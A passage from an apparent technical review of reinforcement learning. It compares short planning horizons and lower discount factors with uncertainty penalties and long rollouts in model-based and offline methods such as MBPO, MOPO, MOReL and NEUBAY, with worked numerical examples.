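The model that scores the policies has errors too. With five trajectories, the held-out part contains about 17 transitions, so at least three of the 20 state-action pairs have no data in it. Jiang and colleagues also warn that a small sample can make the environment look less random than it is, which may make a short-sighted policy look better than it should. Cross-validation can favour a longer horizon only if the records contain the late consequences that make it worthwhile.

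### Deeper search can make play worse

A long horizon can also hurt performance when the model is exact but the planner can only sample from it. Jiang and colleagues showed this in RockSample, a standard test in which a robot moves around a grid of valuable and worthless rocks. The robot's sensor is less reliable from further away. Their planner, UCT, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions from the current situation and concentrates on the promising ones.

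UCT planned with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated sequences, and the maximum length of a sequence was varied up to 20 steps. UCT always earned the most reward at an intermediate maximum length, and the best length increased with the number of sequences. When the number of sequences is fixed, a deeper search spreads them over more possible futures, so each estimate rests on fewer simulations.

In the early 1980s, the computer scientists Dana Nau and Judea Pearl showed a similar effect in game-playing programs, known as game-tree pathology, in which searching more moves ahead can lead to worse decisions. Such a program estimates who is winning in the positions where its search stops, then works backwards, assuming that each player picks the move that looks best. An error in the estimates can change which move looks best at each step.

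Suppose every position has two moves and, at every depth, 62 percent of positions are wins for the player about to move. The program misjudges 5 percent of the positions where its search stops, and its errors are independent. It then misjudges the current position 7 percent of the time when it searches two moves ahead, 11 percent at four moves, and 27 percent at ten.

Chess programs nevertheless tend to play better when they search deeper. The usual explanations are that neighbouring positions in real games tend to have similar values, and that a deeper search reaches some positions where the game is over, so the program doesn't need to estimate their value. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) found that more search can also make UCT's decisions worse in a family of artificial games.

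### When a lower factor helps less

Amit and colleagues studied which kinds of data make a lower discount factor useful. Their agents learned values without a world model, in random environments on a four-by-four grid. Most tests measured the error in the estimated values of a fixed policy. A lower discount factor could reduce this error considerably when data were scarce, but it usually helped less with more data.

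A lower discount factor also helped more when the agent's movements mixed slowly, meaning that its position depended for a long time on where it had started. Two records of 50 steps then tend to cover the grid poorly, which makes the estimates noisier. But Amit and colleagues cite an earlier result that a low factor introduces less error when mixing is fast. Slow mixing can therefore increase both the noise that a lower factor reduces and the error that it adds. The first effect was larger in these grids, but it may not be elsewhere.

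A lower discount factor works poorly when the data cover states and actions unevenly, so Rathnam and colleagues compared it with adding the same number of imaginary observations to every action in every state. The imaginary observations did better across their test environments. A little unevenness may not matter much, however. The random trajectories of Jiang and colleagues did not cover all states and actions equally, yet the results were similar when they sampled states and actions directly.

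Lefebvre and Durand found that agents tend to lose less by planning over a short horizon when they can't fully observe their state. They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using discount factors from 0 to 0.98. With exact sensors, agents with the highest factor did best. With slightly noisy sensors, agents with a lower factor, and so a shorter horizon, could do better. With very noisy sensors, no agent learned the task.

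In Lefebvre and Durand's random environments, the agent chose each action from its latest observation alone, so it could not combine several observations to work out which state it was in. An agent with a memory can do this, and it may benefit from giving up some reward to get observations that help.

### Information costs now and pays later

The value of information is the improvement in later decisions that an agent expects from learning something now. The agent gives something up immediately to get the information, but the benefit comes later, sometimes only after several observations.

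*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) tests agents that can give up points for observations before making a final choice. In one task, a target is in one of 64 squares. Each scan subtracts 1 point and indicates, with 80 percent accuracy, which half of the squares contains the target. Six scans are available, and each divides the squares differently. Choosing the right square adds 10 points, and choosing a wrong one subtracts 50. The table shows what an agent can expect if it makes a given number of different scans and then picks the most likely square.

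| Scans | Chance of picking the right square | Expected reward after paying for scans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | −49.1 |
| 1 | 2.5% | −49.5 |
| 2 | 4.0% | −49.6 |
| 3 | 6.4% | −49.2 |
| 4 | 10.2% | −47.9 |
| 6 | 26.2% | −40.3 |

The first three scans lower the net expected reward, so an agent has no reason to begin scanning unless it considers a fourth scan.

Cooper and Velasquez's planner looked two steps ahead. In 600 episodes it never scanned, and it found the target 1.5 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A second agent used the same two-step search but also received a bonus for information, equal to the expected reduction in its uncertainty, measured as entropy. It made about 18 scans per episode and found the target 74 percent of the time. In a later, larger run, the success rates were 2.5 and 66.5 percent.

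The bonus also helped in a version of RockSample with eight rocks. The information-seeking agent collected 2.15 good rocks per episode, compared with 0.45 for the planner without a bonus, and both rarely collected bad ones.

A bonus can thus make up for a short search, but it can also lead to too much testing. In a task where the penalty for a wrong choice was only 1, the agent with the bonus earned 0.39 on average, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary planner.

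Cooper and Velasquez also varied the discount factor on two other tasks. In the first, the agent can run tests before choosing among four diagnoses. In the second, it can inspect four options, one of which gives a reward of 10 while the others give 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the information-seeking agent's success rate was higher than the ordinary planner's by 7 percentage points on the first task and 22 on the second.

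With a discount factor of 0.9, this advantage disappeared on both tasks, and the two agents made about the same number of observations. On the diagnosis task, the information-seeking agent was 1 point ahead at 0.95 and 1.6 points behind at 0.9. With 500 episodes per setting, either difference could be due to chance. These results contradict the paper's claim elsewhere that performance is robust to the discount factor.

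Cooper and Velasquez say that heavy discounting makes the effective horizon shorter than the number of observations the agent needs. This explanation doesn't fit the second task well, because a discount factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of ten steps, and the undiscounted agent made only about five inspections.

The loss from delay probably matters more. Suppose an agent is 70 percent sure which option is best and so expects 7.3 from choosing now. Waiting one step to inspect again lowers that value by 0.73 at a discount factor of 0.9, by 0.37 at 0.95 and by 0.07 at 0.99. The bonus for an inspection with 80 percent accuracy is at most 0.19, so of these three factors, it can exceed the loss from delay only at 0.99.

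Discounting doesn't always prevent information gathering. In a third task, the penalty was 100 for a wrong choice and 1 for an observation. Both agents succeeded at least 99 percent of the time at every discount factor from 0.9 to 1, presumably because even a discounted loss of 100 outweighs the penalties for several observations.

The agents in these tests had exact models of their environment, so there were no model errors for a lower discount factor to protect against. The results show how much a short horizon can reduce performance, but not whether that loss would exceed the benefit for an agent with a poor model.

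### What random environments leave out

An agent that keeps learning could improve its model by trying unfamiliar actions, but a short horizon gives it less reason to try them. The simulations by Jiang and colleagues don't capture this drawback because their agent received all its data in advance and never updated its model.

Random environments also seldom include rare, delayed disasters. In the environments Jiang and colleagues used, average rewards were always between 0 and 1, and the agent received the reward for an action immediately. It could usually recover from a bad move within a few steps. Such environments cannot contain anything like a penalty of 50 that arrives ten steps after the mistake that caused it.

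A short-horizon planner would probably ignore such a disaster, but a longer horizon helps only if the model includes the disaster. If an action leads to disaster once in 100 tries, 25 observations of it will include no disaster 78 percent of the time. In those cases, an agent that treats its model as correct will overlook the danger however far ahead it plans.

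## Deep learning experiments on how far to look ahead

Nobody knows the best policy for a walking robot or a game of Go, so deep learning researchers can't calculate the planning loss and instead compare the rewards that different agents earn. Most of their experiments shorten the horizon by having the agent simulate fewer steps or learn through fewer intermediate estimates, rather than by lowering the discount factor. The agent relies on a neural network to estimate the value of everything that follows.

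### Short rollouts from real states

Before 2019, many methods started every rollout at the beginning of the task, so practising the end of a long task required a long rollout. Compounding error made such rollouts unreliable, and researchers tested these methods on shortened versions of standard tasks. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) started rollouts from states the agent had actually visited. If a robot has to walk for 1,000 steps, a five-step rollout from a state recorded at step 900 lets it practise the end of the walk, and the model's errors compound over only five steps.

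Their method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), repeats four operations:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and records what happens.
2. Several neural networks learn from the records to predict the next state and reward.
3. The agent picks recorded states at random and simulates k steps from each with its current policy. A randomly chosen network makes each prediction.
4. The agent uses the simulated steps to improve its policy and its value estimates.

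*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the networks learn from the recorded states, which therefore determine where the model is accurate, and that rollouts also start from these states. The agent therefore relies on the model only over short windows around familiar states and, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, uses value estimates to account for long-term consequences.

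Longer rollouts have a benefit to set against their errors. The records come from earlier versions of the policy, while a rollout follows the current one. Let ε_π be the largest share of probability that the new policy moves to different actions, and ε_m the share that the model puts on the wrong outcomes at each step under the new policy. Janner and colleagues derived a bound on how much the method can overestimate the new policy's return. For rewards up to r_max, it simplifies to

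$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\,\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

The first term shrinks as k grows, and the second increases. One more simulated step lowers the bound only if the discounted policy change, γᵏε_π, is larger than the model error, ε_m. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best length is 69 steps if the model error is half as large as the policy change, and 11 steps if it is 90 percent as large. If the model error is at least as large as the policy change, the best length is zero.

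This trade-off depends on a measurement of how quickly the model's prediction errors grow as the policy changes. In an earlier version of the bound, Janner and colleagues made no assumption about how well the model predicts the results of new behavior, so they had to add 2ε_π to the model error. An extra step would then help only if γᵏε_π were larger than ε_m + 2ε_π, which is impossible, so by this bound it was best not to use the model at all. But when they tested trained models on changed policies, errors grew more slowly for models trained on more data. They used the measured rate to justify rollouts.

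In experiments with model-based policy optimization (MBPO), many short rollouts let agents learn much faster than other recent model-based methods did, and the agents eventually performed as well as the best ones trained without a model. MBPO also worked on tasks so long that other model-based methods failed completely.

### A different length in each state

Using a single rollout length assumes that the model is equally reliable everywhere. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) varies the length from state to state.

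They used rollouts for value expansion, a variant of temporal-difference learning. The agent simulates further steps from the next state, adds up their rewards, and uses a value estimate for the state where the simulation ends rather than for the next state.

To find out how far to trust the model, the agent compares each recorded transition with the model's prediction and treats the distance between them as a reward. It can then learn how much error to expect over the next h steps the same way it learns values. The expected error can be high even in a state where the model predicts well, if the agent is about to enter a state where the model predicts badly.

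The agent averages the results of all rollout lengths up to a maximum. Length h gets a weight proportional to

$$e^{-E(s,h)/\tau}$$

where E(s,h) is the total error it expects from state s, and τ sets how much error it tolerates. With a maximum of three steps, the average length is 1.5 where the model is exact. Where each step adds an error equal to τ, the average drops to about 0.5.

Xiao and colleagues tested adaptive rollout lengths in a maze of four rooms, with a model that was exact in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. With a fixed rollout length, learning diverged. The adaptive agent used longer rollouts only where the model was accurate, and it did better than an agent without a model. A lower discount factor would have shortened the agent's plans in all four rooms. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* later added adaptive rollouts to MBPO.

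### Short rollouts with an exact model

If model error were the only reason to keep rollouts short, an agent with an exact model should gain from longer ones. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues tested this in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) by using the simulator itself as the model. They tried value expansion with rollouts of 0 to 30 steps on five control tasks, including pole balancing and running.

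Lengthening rollouts improved performance for the first few steps, but going beyond five steps brought no further gain and sometimes reduced performance. At best, the exact model raised final performance by about 20 percent compared with a learned model or no model. On four simple video games, value expansion didn't help even with an exact model.

Palenicek and colleagues looked for the cause. The pattern was the same with a deterministic policy and when they averaged up to 30 rollouts, which suggests it did not come from the extra noise that a partly random policy adds to longer rollouts. Changing the discount factor made no difference either, though they tested this on only one task. The average value estimates were about the same at every rollout length, which is a more promising clue. The value network had probably already learned most of what a longer simulation could have added.

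Some methods instead improve the policy by calculating how a small change in each action would affect rewards later in the rollout. Long rollouts often made these methods perform worse, even with an exact model, partly because the calculated adjustments to the policy could become enormous.

The results don't extend to MBPO, which trains on simulated steps as if they were real. Palenicek and colleagues excluded such methods because they clearly benefit from a perfect model. But in value expansion, finding that short rollouts work best is not evidence that the model is bad.

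In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied search depth in MuZero, a program that learns a model and searches it before choosing an action. The model predicts rewards, values and promising actions, but not what the agent will see. When the researchers limited search depth, MuZero used its value estimate at the cut-off.

One set of experiments covered eight tasks, including Atari games, robot control and Go on a small board. Deep search was often unnecessary, and searching two steps ahead worked surprisingly well even in Go. The exceptions were the hardest reasoning tasks.

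A version that used the model only one step at a time did much worse than the full program, with a median score of 46.7 on a scale where an untrained policy scores 0 and the full program scores 100. Adding a deeper search, used only to calculate what the policy should learn, raised the median to 68.5. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that planning helps mainly during training.

The experiments measured performance after long training, when the value estimates could reflect consequences far beyond the search depth. A shallow search could perform much worse with a poor value estimate.

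### Fewer links in the chain of estimates

Errors can also compound without a world model, because temporal-difference learning builds each value estimate on the next one. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data would solve this problem.

The experiments drew on up to a billion recorded steps for each of four simulated robot tasks, about a thousand times as many as researchers usually use. In one task, a robot arm moves eight cubes into place. In two others, it presses buttons to solve puzzles, and in the fourth, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. The agents had to learn from the recorded steps alone, but they received exact positions instead of camera images.

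None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely with the cubes. Park and colleagues also made one method's neural networks up to 35 times larger, which helped on some tasks but was not enough to master them.

To isolate the cause, one experiment used a kind of combination lock, a long row of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the other sends it back to the start. The agent loses 1 point per step until the lock opens, and the discount factor is 1. One agent updated each value from the estimate one step later, while another added up 64 recorded rewards and used the estimate 64 steps later.

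In a lock with 4,096 states, the first agent's estimate for the starting state depends on a chain of about 4,096 estimates, while the second agent's depends on a chain of 64. If each estimate in the chain added an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the first agent's estimate would be wrong by about 410 points and the second agent's by about 6.

The one-step agent's performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Both agents matched their immediate learning targets about equally well, but the one-step agent's value estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all.

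On the robot tasks, changing only the number of steps per update substantially improved results in many cases. Park and colleagues also tried splitting the policy into two parts, one that chooses an intermediate goal and one that works out how to reach it. Without this split, agents had trouble succeeding even once with the cubes. Their method, SHARSA, combines both changes and was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks, though no method mastered all four.

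These changes don't reduce how much rewards at the end of the task count. With a discount factor of 1, a reward 512 steps away counts in full whether the agent learns in steps of 1 or 64, whereas a discount factor of 0.99 would reduce it to 0.6 percent of its value. Unlike the cropped records in Nidadala and Guthi's examples, the 64-step segments stay connected through the value estimates.

Longer updates also have a weakness, because they assume that the recorded behavior was close to optimal within each segment. If a robot in the records wandered for 60 steps before picking up a cube, the agent may underestimate the value of the state where the wandering began.

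### Longer rollouts and predictions of many steps

Recent work suggests that training the world model better can make longer rollouts useful. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a world model to improve robot policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Like Talvitie's models, theirs learned partly from its own predictions. On a set of long tasks, policies trained in this model succeeded 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 61.4 percent for policies trained in a model that had learned only to predict one step ahead from real data.

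Tang and colleagues compared rollouts of 10, 25 and 50 steps and found that longer ones gave better policies. They suggest this is because the agent gets a reward only for completing the task, and a short rollout from an early stage rarely reaches that point.

Each prediction of Tang and colleagues' model covers five steps, so a 50-step rollout requires only ten predictions. Their agent ignores any value after the end of a rollout. This cutoff comes at every second prediction in ten-step rollouts but only at every tenth in 50-step rollouts, which may be part of why longer rollouts did better. To limit this problem, they start rollouts at many different points, so that a state at the end of one rollout can be in the middle of another.

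A model can also predict many future steps at once, so that it doesn't have to base each prediction on its previous one. Zihan Ding describes such a model in his 2026 thesis, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*. His diffusion world model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a sequence of future states and rewards, much as an image generator produces a picture.

On nine simulated movement tasks, agents trained with the diffusion model performed 44 percent better than agents trained with one-step models. As simulations got longer, performance quickly collapsed with a one-step model but remained good with the diffusion model, even at 31 steps. Agents trained without any model did about as well as those trained with the diffusion model.

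The diffusion model receives the current state, the first action and a target for the total reward, but not the later actions. It uses patterns in the records to predict how similar episodes tended to continue, not what the agent's current policy would do. An agent can't use it to compare two plans that differ only in their later actions.

### Fewer steps without less concern for later results

MBPO, MuZero and 64-step updates can use short horizons because they include an estimate of what comes later. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that without such an estimate, an agent trained on the shortest possible rollouts would learn a policy that "has no concern for the future".

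An estimate of later value can also compensate for a lower discount factor. In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) let an agent plan with a factor γ_p below the true factor γ, but added a term to each reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+(\gamma-\gamma_p)\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]$$

Here h(s′) is a guess at the long-term value of the next state. If the guess equals the true optimal value V*, the added term replaces the value that the lower discount factor removes, because (γ − γ_p)V* + γ_pV* = γV*. The agent then finds the best policy at any planning discount factor γ_p, even zero. If the guess is zero everywhere, the agent just plans with the lower discount factor.

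Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a row of ten squares. Going left soon earns a small reward. Going right leads to a penalty first, but is better overall at the true discount factor of 0.9. An agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.45 and no estimate of later value acts short-sightedly. An agent that plans with the same factor, but estimates later value as the value of moving at random, finds the best policy.

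Moving at random earns even less from the starting square than the short-sighted policy does, but its values provide a better estimate because they rise and fall along the row in roughly the same way as the optimal ones. When Cheng and colleagues used the short-sighted policy's values as the estimate, the agent again failed to find the best policy at 0.45. Their method therefore raises the planning factor towards the true one as the agent gathers data, so a bad estimate gradually loses influence.

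## Experiments comparing uncertainty penalties with shorter horizons

An agent with an unreliable model can keep its full horizon and lower its predictions only where the model is likely to be wrong. It does this with an uncertainty penalty, which is a deduction from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here u(s,a) estimates how unreliable the model is for action a in state s, and λ sets how much reward the agent deducts per unit of u. Most research on these penalties concerns offline reinforcement learning, where the agent can't correct its model by trying actions in the environment.

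### A delayed loss

Suppose an agent can choose Take, which gives an immediate reward of 1 but may cause a loss of 2 after two steps, or Refuse, which gives nothing. The true discount factor is 0.95 and the true probability of the loss is 0.8. Take is then worth 1 − 0.8 × 2 × 0.95², or about −0.44, so the agent should refuse.

An agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.7 counts the loss as at most 0.98, less than the 1 it gains, so it always chooses Take, even if a thousand records show that the loss is certain.

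Now suppose the agent plans with a discount factor of 0.95 but deducts 1/√n from the value of Take, where n is the number of times it has seen Take tried. After three tries the deduction is 0.58, and the agent chooses Take only if none of the three led to a loss. The table compares the planners after three tries.

| Planner | Expected loss if Take causes harm 80% of the time | Expected loss if Take causes harm 40% of the time |
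|---|---|---|
| Factor 0.95, no penalty | 0.05 (wrong 10% of the time) | 0.10 (wrong 35% of the time) |
| Factor 0.7, no penalty | 0.44 (always wrong) | 0 (never wrong) |
| Factor 0.95, with penalty | 0.004 (wrong 1% of the time) | 0.22 (wrong 78% of the time) |

If the probability of the loss is 0.4, Take is worth 0.28, so refusing is a mistake. The agent with the penalty usually refuses after three tries, but after 300 tries the deduction is only 0.06 and the agent almost always chooses Take. The agent that plans at 0.7 never learns to refuse when the probability is 0.8.

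Discounting shrinks both predicted gains and predicted harms, while an uncertainty penalty shrinks predicted gains and enlarges predicted harms. Both methods therefore make the agent more cautious when the uncertain outcome is a delayed gain, as in the choice between Safe and Wait. When the uncertain outcome is a delayed harm, discounting makes the agent less cautious, while the penalty still makes it more cautious.

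*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a proof that a lower discount factor is equivalent to a form of pessimism about the model. But the theorem from Rathnam and colleagues implies that this pessimism applies equally to every action, so it does not steer the agent away from the actions with the least data.

### Penalties from disagreeing models

The best-known penalty method dates from 2020. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, started from an exact formula for how much a model overstates the return of a policy. Let G(s,a) be the amount by which the model overstates the average true value of the next state. Then

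$$\text{predicted return} - \text{true return} = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,G(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where the average is over rollouts in the model. If the penalty λu is at least as large as γ|G| for every state and action, the penalized return can't exceed the true one. The agent then gains nothing by exploiting an error in the model, because the deduction at that step is at least as large as the error.

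A penalty that guarantees this can be very large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and u is the share of probability that the model misplaces, λ has to be 99. Misplacing 1 percent of the probability then reduces the reward by 0.99 per step, nearly the largest reward available. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ.

The agent also has to estimate how much probability its model misplaces. A common method is to train several neural networks on the same records, each with different random starting weights, and measure how much their predictions differ. The networks learn to make similar predictions where there are many records, but tend to disagree where there are too few to determine the answer.

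*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in methods like MOPO as a measure of uncertainty due to lack of data, not of randomness in the environment. However, the original MOPO penalty includes both. Each network predicts a distribution of outcomes, and Yu and colleagues base the penalty on the largest standard deviation predicted by any network. An action with a random outcome would therefore incur a penalty even if the model had enough data to predict the odds exactly.

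The method did better with the penalty than without it on 11 of 12 standard data sets. The penalized agent could still learn behavior that wasn't in the records. In one test, the agent had records of a simulated two-legged robot running and had to make it jump as well. It scored 4,017 on average with the penalty and 2,971 without it, while the best recorded episode scored 1,809. In another test, the records showed a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the agent had to make it run at an angle. It scored 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes a version of the method for real robots.

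### Halting at the edge of the known

Also in 2020, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, proposed a stricter rule. They train four networks and measure the largest distance between any two of their predictions:

$$\text{disc}(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\,\lVert f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\rVert$$

If this distance is above a threshold, the method treats the action as unknown. An agent that takes an unknown action in a rollout moves permanently to a state called HALT, which gives a reward of −κ at every step. In the theory, κ equals the largest possible reward, so halting is as bad as the worst possible future. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, halting has a value of −100.

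Kidambi and colleagues compared this method with planning in the learned model without a safeguard. The unprotected agent learned well at first, but in three of the four simulated robots its performance could drop quickly after a few hundred policy updates. This suggests that the policy had begun to exploit the model's errors. With the halting rule, performance rose almost steadily.

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the published code for MOReL has no permanent HALT state and that its halting penalty differs considerably from the one in the MOReL paper, so these experiments don't test the rule exactly as the theory defines it.

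A softer penalty lets an agent take a few risky steps on its way back to familiar states, which the halting rule prevents. But halting makes long rollouts less dangerous, because the agent never relies on predictions or value estimates from beyond the threshold. MOReL used rollouts of up to 500 steps, while MOPO typically used one to five. Because MOPO combines a penalty with very short rollouts, it is hard to tell what the penalty protects against.

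### Runaway values with an exact model

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the simulator. Every prediction was then correct, so every uncertainty penalty was zero. If model errors were the only problem, the agents should have done at least as well as before.

The methods did much worse on most tasks with the exact model than with a learned model and a penalty. The tests used nine data sets from three simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. With a learned model and a penalty, the leading method scored between 72 and 115. With the exact model, it scored below 20 on five of the nine data sets, including one where its score fell from 115 to 8. Its score barely changed on two of the three data sets for the running robot.

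The cause was that some states appear only at the end of short rollouts. Suppose a robot moves along a line by at most 1 metre per step, its records cover positions from 0 to 10 metres, and the agent simulates five steps from recorded positions. The simulated robot can reach 15 metres only on the last step. The agent uses its value estimate for 15 metres to calculate the value of 14 metres, but it never simulates an action from 15 metres, so it never learns that position's true value. Sims and colleagues call such positions edge-of-reach states.

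If the network overestimates the value of 15 metres, the policy learns to head there. Neural networks also tend to give similar estimates for nearby states, so raising the estimate for 14 metres can raise the one for 15 metres, which in turn raises the next target for 14 metres. An agent that could act in the real environment would eventually go there, get a lower return than the network predicted, and correct the estimate. An offline agent can't make that correction because it can't collect new data.

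In one test with a learned model and no penalty, value estimates rose above 10 billion. At a discount factor of 0.99, a return that large would require rewards of about 100 million per step. The predicted and true rewards both averaged 3.96 per step, so errors in predicted rewards can't explain the estimates.

A simpler experiment isolated the cause. An agent moving around a flat area had exact predictions but trained on 10-step rollouts instead of full 30-step episodes. Its performance improved for a while, then collapsed as it began to ignore the rewards and head for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. The agent learned the task when the researchers supplied the correct values for edge-of-reach states alone, which made up only 0.4 percent of the states for which it needed values.

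Sims and colleagues' own remedy makes the value estimates pessimistic by training at least ten value networks and using the lowest estimate. The estimates tend to differ for edge-of-reach states because none of the networks has learned those values, so the lowest is usually low enough to keep the agent away. With the exact model, this method scored between 76 and 109 on the nine data sets. With a learned model, it did about as well as the best penalized methods.

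They conclude that earlier penalties worked largely by accident. Models tend to be least certain far from the recorded data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be, so penalizing uncertain predictions discourages the agent from going there. Their evidence for this link is moderate. On three data sets, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among value networks was between 0.27 and 0.49.

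Learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks, so model errors may matter more elsewhere. On tasks with camera images, Sims and colleagues kept an uncertainty penalty alongside their own method because it improved performance.

### Long rollouts without a penalty

Another way to reduce the damage from a bad estimate at the cut-off is to move the cut-off further away. After H simulated steps, the agent's learning target is

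$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{j+1}+\gamma^H\,\hat Q_H$$

where the r̂ terms are predicted rewards and Q̂_H is the value estimate at the end of the rollout. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 steps and less than 0.01 after 512 steps. A longer rollout depends less on the value estimate and more on the world model.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) introduces NEUBAY, a Bayesian method with no uncertainty penalty. The agent assigns a probability to each plausible model of the environment and tries to do well on average over them, rather than guarding against the worst model that fits the data.

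Suppose a slot machine has two arms, and all the records come from one that pays half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty will never try the other arm. The Bayesian agent tries it a few times and keeps whichever arm seems better. If it spends 10 of 100 pulls on this test and then always picks the better arm, the expected number of wins falls from 50 to 47 when the unknown arm pays 20 percent of the time, and rises to 80 when it pays 80 percent of the time.

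This strategy depends on being able to stop after a bad result. If the first pull of the unknown arm could do irreversible damage, the large penalty might be better.

NEUBAY's rollouts would be useless if prediction errors compounded quickly, so Ni and colleagues changed several parts of the usual design:

- They train 100 networks instead of the handful common in earlier methods, and each rollout uses the same network from start to finish. The agent thus practises in 100 slightly different but consistent worlds.
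- Each network rescales its internal features to a fixed size before predicting how the state will change, a technique called layer normalization. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so the prediction can't run off exponentially.
- A rollout has no fixed length. It stops when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data, or when the episode ends.
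- The policy has a memory of the whole episode, so it can work out from experience which kind of world it is in.

In one test, the states predicted by networks with layer normalization remained bounded for hundreds of steps, although layer normalization doesn't make predictions correct. Without it, predicted states began to diverge after about 10 steps.

Ni and colleagues tested the method on 33 data sets in four groups. On 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, at least a quarter of the rollouts reached a length that ranged from 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. The table shows the method's average score for each group beside that of the best competing method they list. For the robot hand and the mazes, they limit this comparison to methods that also use a world model.

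| Tasks | Data sets | NEUBAY | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The best competing method on the first group, VIPO, uses a penalty. NEUBAY's average score trailed in every group, though it had the highest score yet reported on 7 of the 33 data sets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. It tended to do well when the records came from poor policies or covered a moderate range of behavior, and badly when they covered a narrow range. In the mazes, narrow records and frequent contact with the ground and walls made the environment hard to model, and the agent got a reward only for reaching the goal.

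The method needed long rollouts. When Ni and colleagues stopped rollouts at a level of disagreement that 10 percent of the recorded steps exceed, the average on the first group fell from 80.1 to 22.5. With a looser limit that only 0.1 percent of the steps exceed, it still fell to 69.6. The agents with shorter rollouts failed in the way Sims and colleagues describe, with value estimates far above what they earned.

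The experiment shows that short rollouts need some protection against inflated values at the cut-off, but not that they are always bad. The comparison kept the other settings that had worked best with long rollouts, which probably put the shorter ones at a disadvantage. The method Sims and colleagues had tested with an exact model, which combines short rollouts with a penalty, scored 80.0 on the same 12 data sets.

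Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY made little difference on average, and a large one lowered the average on the first group to 57.4. But the effect varied greatly between tasks. On one data set for a one-legged hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, and on another from 24.5 to 48.2. On a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, the score rose from 20.8 to 35.9. Each of these gains required a different value of λ. In the four mazes where the agent had succeeded at all, every penalty tested reduced the average score from 43.2 to 12 or less.

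### What each method has to get right

How well a penalty works depends on the estimate of uncertainty it uses. If the estimate is too low by the same proportion everywhere, a larger λ can correct it. But if it is too low for some actions and too high for others, no single λ will suit them all, much as no single discount factor suits both an action with ten records and one with a thousand.

Networks can also all make the same mistake. If a disaster is so rare that the records don't include one, all the networks may predict that the action is safe, and a penalty based on their disagreement will then be close to zero. A penalty based on the number of records, like the 1/√n in the earlier example, would still deduct something.

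A short rollout instead depends on the value estimate where it stops. In the original example, Take causes a loss of 2 with a probability of 0.8, and a one-step rollout ends before the loss. If the agent counts everything after that point as zero, it will choose Take. With the correct estimate of −1.52 at that point, it values Take at −0.44 and refuses, as it would after a longer simulation.

A common choice is to end a rollout early and assign zero reward to everything after that point. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that does this when the model becomes unreliable, and shows that it is equivalent to a version of MOReL's halting rule. Stopping early penalizes the agent if all rewards are positive. But if the expected return from continuing is negative, stopping improves the agent's return, so the rule could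 attract the agent to the states where the model is least reliable.

NEUBAY relies on both kinds of estimate, because disagreement among its networks determines where a rollout stops and a value estimate replaces the rewards after that point. If value estimates are still too high, Ni and colleagues suggest lowering the discount factor or slowing the training of the policy's memory. They suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty when safety is critical.

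These methods also require a choice of λ, the threshold or the discount factor. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each data set by running the finished policies in the true environment. They describe this as common practice, including for the methods they compared against. A hospital with only patient records can't do this, because it would have to try many candidate policies on patients to find out which setting was safe.

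## Whether better world models remove the case for short horizons

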